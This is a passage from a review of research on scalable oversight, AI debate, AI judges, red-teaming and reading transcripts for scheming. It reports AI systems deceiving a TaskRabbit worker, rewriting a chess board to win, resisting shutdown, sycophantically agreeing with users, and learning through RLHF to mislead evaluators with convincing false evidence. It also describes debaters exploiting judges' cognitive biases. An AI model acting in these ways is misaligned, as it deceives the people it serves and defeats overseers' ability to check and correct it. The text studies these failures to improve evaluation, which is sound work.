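Bowman and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2022. In their experiment, people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without its help. The researchers suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had contributed.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

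A person who answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, even if she has no skill at evaluating the model's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. Together they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. If the model improves to 95%, they score 96%, so she adds only one point. She adds nothing once the model knows everything she knows.

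The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They may have talked longer about harder questions, which they would have got wrong more often anyway. On a reading comprehension task in the same experiment, the researchers found no link between conversation length and accuracy, and they concede that deferring doesn't explain why people and the model did better together on that task.

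### Showing evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for a form of help that people would use without trusting it too much. They had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, and built an AI rater that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People working alone averaged 75.1%, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%.

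The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People helped because their accuracy fell less than the AI's on these sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones.

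They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. The table compares each group's accuracy on the 280 sentences with that of raters who had no help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search results and quotations | Better (79.3% vs 71.3%) | No significant change (64.0% vs 61.5%) |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
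| Verdict only | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Opposing arguments and verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. Reasoning with a verdict helped raters most when the AI was right but hurt them most when it was wrong, so it made no significant difference overall on these sentences. Raters relied on the AI too much, even though the interface had warned them in several places that the verdict could be incorrect and the evidence misleading.

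Quotations leave the final inference to the rater, and they can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. But an AI can still mislead raters by choosing a one-sided set of quotations. This AI was trying to find the truth, so the experiment doesn't show how raters would cope with one that wasn't.

In a later round, raters helped by quotations raised the combined accuracy of people and AI from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. By the last round, people working alone scored 82.7% on the full set. Quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Developers who adopt a form of help because it works for new raters should therefore test it again as those raters gain experience.

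She should also measure accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, because overall accuracy can hide a serious loss. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of reports, and its help raises a reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 95% on those reports but lowers it from 70% to 40% on the others. The reviewer's overall accuracy rises from 79% to 89.5%, but she now misses 60% of the AI's errors instead of 30%, which makes her worse at her job if the developer employs her to catch those errors.

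### Debate between two AIs

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed another form of help, called debate. Two equally capable AIs defend different answers to a question and criticise each other's arguments, and a human judge decides which answer is right. The developer can then train the AIs on her decisions. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If so, the judge still has to recognise a flaw in an argument, but she doesn't have to find it herself, because the opposing AI has a reason to point it out.

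Researchers usually compare debate with advice from a single AI, which they assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Two recent experiments made this comparison with judges whose existing beliefs were likely to affect their decisions.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The advisers and debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and judges could question them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments.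 About half the judges held a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
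| Carro and colleagues | Half with a false belief | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. When the adviser argued against a judge who had started out right, the judge kept the right answer only about half the time. Debate was not significantly better than the adviser at correcting wrong answers. Judges who had been confident in a wrong answer changed it in 33% of debates and 42% of sessions with an adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. For sceptics, debate's advantage over the adviser in final accuracy could also be due to chance.

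Carro and colleagues found a larger improvement, but their judges' initial accuracy was very low. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would put the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy at roughly 47% to 68%. Debate clearly improved their answers, but the result doesn't establish that they ended up doing better than chance. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them.

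Combining judges' separate answers helped more than having judges discuss the debate. A majority vote after the debate was 62.5% accurate, and a vote that gave more weight to confident judges was 65.3% accurate. In groups that discussed the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold.

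The comparison with a single adviser makes debate look better than it should, because a real AI usually gives its best answer and is right much more than half the time. When Recchia and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no public experiment in which human judges using any scalable oversight method had outperformed people who simply consulted a modern frontier model of this kind. Jain and colleagues showed their raters opposing arguments, which didn't help either. But the AI hadn't been trained to argue both sides, and raters may have ignored the arguments because they had twice as much text to read as with any other form of help.

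### Debaters who exploit the judge's biases

Debate gives an AI a reason to find its opponent's errors, but also to learn what sways the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a debater can gain by appealing to the judge's biases. They had AIs debate which of two suspects was guilty in short detective stories with known solutions. Then they rewrote one side's arguments in one of four styles meant to exploit a bias: repeating its opening points to anchor the judge, using logical fallacies, adding professional jargon or arguing at greater length. They left the other side's arguments unchanged.

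Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The estimates for the four styles ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so it isn't clear which styles work.

The experiment used only four stories, and the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also gave the longer version an extra supporting reason, so not all of the effect was due to style. But nobody had trained these debaters to win. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts could learn which styles sway its judges without anyone instructing it to.

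Experiments with AI judges suggest this is a real risk. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task well. But the paper predicts that, with current models and methods, debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them, for example with word limits. Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but all four did worse as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

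### Arguments that survive unknown human errors

If debaters can exploit biases that judges can't identify themselves, the rules of the debate have to allow for errors that nobody has located. Hilton and Irving (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, propose such a rule on theoretical grounds in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

They imagine a long debate that breaks a difficult question into many small ones, some of which go to a human judge. They assume that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In symbols, if questions x come from a distribution μ, then:

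P(the judge is wrong about x) ≤ ε

One AI, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute her. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that flags at most a share ε of questions. Whenever the debate reaches a flagged question, he can replace the judge's answer with any other answer.

Bob could flag exactly the questions on which the judge is wrong, so Alice can't safely rely on those answers. He could also flag any other set of the same size. When both have unlimited computing power, Alice therefore wins only if she has an argument that would still hold despite errors in any such set.

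The judge doesn't need to know what she is biased about. Suppose ε is 1% and Alice argues that a filter against dangerous requests is safe. If her whole case depends on the judge's opinion that instructions for making one chemical are harmless, Bob can flag questions about that chemical, reverse the judge's answer and win. If Alice can also support her conclusion with test results, the filter's code and records of attempted attacks, Bob may have to flag more than 1% of questions to win.

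The rule depends on which questions the 1% refers to. A judge may be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask her, but trained debaters might steer towards unusual questions that fall mostly within that 1%. In an invented example, nine-tenths of the questions she receives in the debate come from the small set she gets wrong. Hilton and Irving conclude that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough for safety. Bob could flag that whole set, but he could then also defeat true claims that depend on it. If the 1% instead refers to the questions that come up in the debate, the developer can at least see them, but the judge may be wrong on more than 1% of them.

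Bob's rule may also be too large to write down. The proposed solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and ask him about each question as it comes up. The developer resets Cliff after every question so that he can't adapt, and tests him on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't flag too many. But Cliff would have to work out a lot in advance, and Hilton and Irving don't yet know how to avoid that.

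A reader of their post asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the important questions have no known answers. The respondent suggested having larger teams with more expertise and time answer a sample of questions, which only works if the developer knows what distribution to sample from. Another option, which the respondent conceded "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the method stops producing useful work and then lower it slightly. The setting would then depend on how cautious the developer can be and still get useful work, rather than on how often people are wrong.

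Another objection is that a narrow question may always depend on the answers to only a tiny share of all questions. If Bob can flag every question about one computer program, for example, Alice may be unable to prove anything about it that depends on human judgement. The rule would then block true claims as well as false ones.

### Whether AI judges escape the problem

A developer could replace the human judge with an AI, which doesn't get tired and can judge thousands of answers, but AI judges have biases too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), stronger judges were less biased than weaker ones, but one of the stronger models, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was reversed.

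Wu tested whether AI judges accept a false account of their own choices, as many human participants had. Fifteen models each compared pairs of answers and explained which they preferred. A follow-up message calmly told them that they had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

This test was easier than the human one because the models' original replies were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only their choice in the first reply, without reasons, four accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim. Some of the others had apparently been detecting false claims by comparing them with their written reasons.

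Mild pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message correctly named the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. That figure excludes two of the fifteen models because a coding error affected this test for them. Some switching is reasonable when two answers are close in quality, but a judge that switches this often is mostly repeating the user's opinion. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are weaker than today's best, so newer judges may switch less often.

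A reviewer who tells an AI checker her opinion before asking for its verdict may get that opinion back and mistake it for independent confirmation. She should ask for the verdict without giving her opinion, preferably in a new conversation.

Debate doesn't reliably help AI judges. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges they told to act as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges scored up to 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

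Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then K judges reduce the variance of the average error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 for panels of one model, Qwen3, on one set of test questions. At a correlation of 0.95, seven judges are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones. Mixing models from different companies helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

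Discussion can make similar AI judges worse. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate. When only one judge had the right answer, it gave that answer up 25.8% of the time. When only one had the wrong answer, it corrected itself just 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, and discussion raised the accuracy of such panels with seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models and backgrounds together, so they can't say which change mattered.

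The same reasoning applies to pairing a human reviewer with an AI judge. Suppose a developer plants 100 errors, and the human misses 30 while the AI misses 10. If their misses are independent, both will miss about three, so the human catches about seven of the AI's ten. But if both miss nine, perhaps because confident prose persuades them both, the human catches only one of the ten. Their separate scores are the same in both cases, so the developer has to count the errors that both miss to tell the cases apart.

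## Red-teaming and reading transcripts of model behaviour

A developer relies on red-teamers and reviewers to find the kinds of errors she hasn't thought to plant. They choose what to look for and decide what counts as a finding, so bias can enter at both steps.

### What a clean result means

Red-teamers test for the harms they can imagine and tend to stop when they run out of ideas. If they have found nothing by then, the model seems safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low, because testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of testing they do.

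Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations. A team that holds 500 typical conversations has a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous advice (0.999^500). If the model gives such advice only to people who mention that they are pregnant, and nobody on the team thinks to mention it, the team will find none even in 50,000 conversations.

Clean results also become harder to interpret as models improve. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) notes that red-teamers may need more effort to elicit recognisable harms from more robust models. A team that puts in the same effort as last year may therefore find less, even if serious faults remain.

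### Where red-teamers look

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, compared what red-teamers test with what users complain about. They sorted four sets of conversations into 20 topics. One set contained conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's bad behaviour. Two came from earlier red-teaming with fairly open instructions, by Anthropic and at the hacker conference DEF CON. The fourth came from STAR's own 225 red-teamers, who had specific assignments. These are the shares of each set that fell into some of the topics:

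| Source | Conversations | Advice and recommendations | Help with malicious acts | Gender bias and racism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' complaints | 3,165 | 30% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Anthropic | 3,767 | 0.5% | 21% | 6% |
| DEF CON | 3,883 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 3% |
| STAR | 3,976 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 42% |

Nearly a third of the users' complaints were about advice and recommendations, a topic red-teamers hardly touched. Some of this gap is reasonable, since users may flag an answer that is merely useless, while red-teamers look for serious harm. Differences in writing style may also have affected the sorting. But the Anthropic and DEF CON conversations clustered in areas the instructions hadn't singled out, so letting people choose freely doesn't guarantee a broad search.

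Red-teamers' training may also narrow what they look for. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most testing is in English, and most red-teamers employed by AI companies know little about culture, history, law or ethics. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets, all with a background in computer science. Twenty described red-teaming as searching a huge space of possible prompts, and two described it as detecting offensive or contradictory text. The researchers attribute the difference to training, though people who specialised in language processing described it both ways. A team that treats red-teaming as a search through prompts can try many wordings without trying many kinds of harm.

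### How testers' backgrounds change what they find and flag

In STAR, members of the targeted demographic group carried out half of the attacks, and outsiders carried out the other half. Their success rates did not differ significantly, but the two sets of attackers may still have found different faults.

Background did affect what people flagged when they read the conversations. Members of the targeted group said that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Group members flagged 45% overall, but the combined figures are less reliable because the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 39% in one place and 30% in another, and neither fits with a rate of 41% for each rule.

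Group members objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model let a user's offensive remark pass, and to accept a conversation because the model had added a disclaimer. A panel drawn from only one group would miss some of what the other noticed.

Most such differences are small. *Whose View of Safety?* reports a probability of 0.55 that a woman gave an image a higher harm score than a man did, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57. These probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, so a developer who wants to know what a group finds harmful should ask its members about their own reactions. The researchers favoured images that had divided trained raters, so the differences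 are probably smaller for clear cases.

People can also use their own experience to decide what to test. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had attended regional universities in South Korea, whose graduates are stereotyped as less able. The participants drew on discrimination they had faced to devise strategies for exposing the same prejudice in chatbots. The work also caused them stress and made some reflect negatively on their group. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that outsiders would have found less.

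Experts have their own leanings too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed systematically because each followed a coherent but different clinical philosophy. If a developer hires one psychiatrist to look for harmful answers, the results will depend on which psychiatrist it is.

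### Assigning areas to search

STAR's instructions gave each red-teamer a rule to try to make the model break, a type of use to imitate, a level of aggressiveness and sometimes a demographic group to target. The researchers combined these at random. They found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although it showed no significant difference by race or gender alone. Red-teamers left to choose for themselves might not have tried enough of these combinations to reveal the pattern.

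Assignment also gives more influence to whoever writes the list. STAR's conversations clustered too, mostly in areas the researchers had chosen. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which describes a public red-teaming exercise, cites the criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's own categories of harm over those users might name. The developer should therefore base part of the list on users' complaints and let outsiders write another part. Some time should also be left for free search, since Weidinger and colleagues warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under detailed instructions.

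The final report should give the number of attempts in each area, including the areas with none. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the team tested for a harm and found nothing or never tested for it.

### The parallel with ape language

Red-teaming transcripts are especially hard to interpret when the suspected fault is scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want. A reader who expects deception may see it in an honest mistake, and one who expects competence may dismiss real deception as a reasonable choice.

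*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee whose trainers raised her like a child, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Ape-language researchers noted the most impressive moments without working out how often they would occur by chance.

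Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to talk with his chimpanzee Nim, eventually recorded every interaction and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" just repeated the signs for "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you". A simpler explanation was that Nim kept signing until he got the orange.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think research on scheming risks similar errors. Many who do this research worry about dangerous AI and belong to a close-knit community, which makes confirmation bias more likely. The paper criticises reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations.

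In a well-known anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks because they might be intended to confuse the opponent, even though they might just be bad moves.

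They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model must finish a task "at all costs" but also shut itself down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often over dessert, its wavering over shutdown may show only that it has trouble with conflicting instructions.

### How researchers defend this work

Researchers who defend the criticised experiments accept much of this, including the need for controls when estimating how likely a model is to misbehave. But they argue that the evidence required depends on the claim. If a developer claims that her model always follows its rules, a red-teamer can refute her with one violation, without a control group.

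This is right, but it only works if everyone agrees that the transcript shows a violation. If a model deletes a file it was clearly told to keep, there is little to interpret. If it tells a user something false, the reader still has to rule out an honest mistake, and a control can help with that.

The defenders reject the complaint about describing models in terms of beliefs and intentions. To deceive someone is to try to make them believe something you don't believe yourself, so researchers can't define deception without mentioning beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about their own personality. The defenders reply that users nearly always meet the model in one role, the helpful assistant, so that character's beliefs and goals matter for safety, whatever is behind it.

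Another argument is that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it would be so dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues reply that judging evidence by the importance of the outcome encourages confirmation bias. A developer can respect both points by taking precautions on weak evidence while still describing it as weak.

### A dispute over shutdown

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* shows how much a control can change an interpretation. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. Google DeepMind ran a similar test on its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

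| Version | Complied immediately |
| --- | --- |
| No advance warning of the shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive did. It also counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance. The 93% of runs classed as non-compliant in the first version therefore include some in which the model only tried to hand in its answers early.

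Google DeepMind's team may have had expectations of its own, because it rewrote the instructions after reading how its company's model had failed and was looking for an innocent explanation. It partly guarded against this by trying the new instructions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which also complied every time. But Palisade's own clearer instructions had reduced resistance without eliminating it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, also found that the wording mattered.

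In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader objected that the innocent explanation is itself worrying. The reader argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths has worked out that staying on helps it reach a goal, and that it could apply the same reasoning to more dangerous goals. The control in the last row is good evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake, but it doesn't answer this objection. The two sides mostly agree about what the model did but disagree about which behaviour would be alarming. They could have settled that disagreement, or at least stated it, before anyone read a transcript.

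### How accurately people read AI reasoning

Google DeepMind based its explanation partly on the reasoning text that Gemini wrote before acting. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of such a text affect later parts. The researchers showed 80 people with university degrees an AI's reasoning about easy maths problems, up to a marked sentence. Participants had to say which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change the marked one. The researchers knew the answer because they had removed each sentence and run the model again.

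Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither taking longer nor having experience with AI helped. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time, so asking more readers would not have fixed the low accuracy.

In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres is an obvious choice. Presumably, removing that sentence made no difference because the model could still find the distance in the original problem.

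The example shows that the test is narrow, since a reader can understand the logic of an argument perfectly and still fail to predict what the model will write when one sentence is missing. The experiment also didn't test whether people can detect deception, and an explicit plan to mislead a user may be easier to interpret than a "Hmm". Still, the results are a good reason to distrust causal stories about transcripts. If a reviewer thinks a model lied because it had read a certain email, she should remove the email and run the model again, many times if its answers vary.

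### When no answer key exists

Readers often disagree about whether an AI has deceived someone. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 people read transcripts of AI agents interacting and answered yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as persuasion, deception and coercion. When two people read the same transcript, they gave the same answer 68% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.27. The readers also checked claims that an AI scorer had labelled false, and accepted the label for 85% of them. But pairs of readers agreed with each other about these labels little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.01). Because the readers saw the scorer's label before judging, some may have accepted it without checking.

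Three readers agreed more closely in *Four Bridges* (2026), where they used a fixed rubric to classify deception in a game and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71. They read only 24 runs, and the task was different, so the rubric may not fully explain the higher agreement. Nobody can check such verdicts against an answer key, because no true label exists for whether each response was deceptive, as *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) notes about its own data. But a developer can know which model and conditions produced a transcript, which is enough to run a controlled test.

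### A protocol for search and interpretation

1. Assign areas to search, and record how many attempts the team makes in each.
2. Before anyone reads the transcripts, write down what would count as a finding and what would count against it. For a lie, the transcript might have to show that the model had the correct information and told the user something else. Making the same error when it has nothing to gain would count against it.
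3. Mix in control transcripts from a model without the suspected tendency, matched for task and length.
4. Have a second person read them without knowing the hypothesis or which transcripts are controls, and allow "can't tell" as an answer.
5. Report how often readers flagged the controls as well as how often they flagged the test transcripts.

A control model may itself have some tendency to deceive, in which case the comparison will underestimate the problem. A useful alternative is to run the same model without the motive, as Google DeepMind did when it moved the shutdown to after the maths. Summerfield and colleagues also praise an Anthropic experiment for making a similar comparison, between a model's behaviour when it had been led to expect retraining and its behaviour when it hadn't.

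Researchers already use parts of this protocol. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a reviewer checked an AI judge by reading 30 transcripts without seeing its verdicts or the name of the model. The reviewer ignored some file edits as unimportant, but the written definition counted any edit, so the researchers sided with the AI judge. The definition may have been too strict, but the researchers hadn't written it to settle the dispute.

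### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator reads 60 transcripts from a model that may be deceiving users, mixed with 60 controls. She flags 18 of the test transcripts (30%) and 12 of the controls (20%).

The reader flags 30% of the model's transcripts, but also 20% of the control transcripts, where there should be nothing to find. The evidence of deception is therefore the difference of 10 percentage points, not the 30% that the developer might have reported without the controls. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/60 + 0.2 × 0.8/60), or about 7.9 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −5 to 25 points, so the model might be deceiving users fairly often or not at all.

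The developer shouldn't report this as a clean result either. If the true difference is 10 points, she would need about 290 transcripts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it. She could also look at what the reader flagged in the controls. If most of the 12 were simple arithmetic mistakes, she could tighten the definition of deception and test it on new transcripts.

The comparison depends on the reader not knowing which transcripts are controls. If knowing made her flag four more test transcripts and four fewer controls, the totals would become 22 and 8, and the difference would rise to 23 points, with an interval from about 8 to 38. The developer would have what looks like clear evidence of deception, although the models' behaviour hadn't changed.

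## What biased ratings do to a trained model, and how far statistics can correct them

Misjudging a transcript can have wider effects when the judgement is used as training data than when it goes into a single report, because it can change how a chatbot answers millions of people. The reward model learns the raters' bias, and training pushes the chatbot's answers towards it. Evaluators who share that bias then approve the new chatbot.

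### From the raters' bias to the reward

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human comparisons, makes the model more sycophantic. They consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

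Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model to favour either kind. If P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, the raters' bias is the average log-odds over all these pairs:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and there is enough data, the average reward is B higher for agreeing answers than for correcting answers. If the formula fits only roughly, the average reward is still higher for agreeing answers as long as B is large compared with the misfit.

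B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. In an invented example, they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten. In the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous, they choose the correction 99% of the time. Averaging the log-odds across pairs gives B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so correction earns slightly more reward on average.

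Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why B might be positive. Raters may find it kinder to support the user, or they may share the user's mistake. A rater who shares it will think the correction is wrong and, because of naive realism, see no reason to suspect her own judgment. The researchers therefore expect more sycophancy when the person who writes a question also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

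### How training amplifies the bias

Training raises the chatbot's rewards while limiting how far it strays from the original model. In the ideal case, the chance of each answer y after training is proportional to:

(original chance of y) × exp(β × r(y))

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Training makes a behaviour more common if the original model's answers that show it have a higher average exp(β × r) than those that don't. If the original model agrees with a share p of false beliefs and β is small, training raises that share by about β × p × (1 − p) × B.

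Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, so that agreeing answers always earn 0.41 more. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. This invented table gives the share of false beliefs the model agrees with after training:

| Training pressure (β) | Original model agrees 30% of the time | Original model agrees 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
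| 5 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 37% |

Raters with a mild preference for agreement can produce a model that almost always agrees. Light training has little effect on a model that rarely agreed to begin with, but heavy training can still change it a lot.

Rewards vary both among answers that agree with the user and among answers that correct the user, and heavy training favours the answers with the highest rewards. If a few agreeing answers score extremely well, agreement can therefore become more common even when correcting answers score higher on average. The same can happen with best-of-N selection, in which the developer generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

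The derivation assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so Shapira and colleagues tested its main prediction. For each question containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

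The prediction held, but these reward models scored the correction higher on most questions, so training against them wouldn't make every answer more sycophantic. The experiment also started from finished reward models, so it supports the derivation's step from reward to behaviour but doesn't show that biased raters caused the rewards for agreement.

### Training that fools the evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes a model better at fooling people. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training without saying which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

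| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model built on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made the evidence they invented for wrong answers more convincing. Their faulty programs became harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't making less effort.

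In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the paper's code and described serious flaws. The training software cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding correct.

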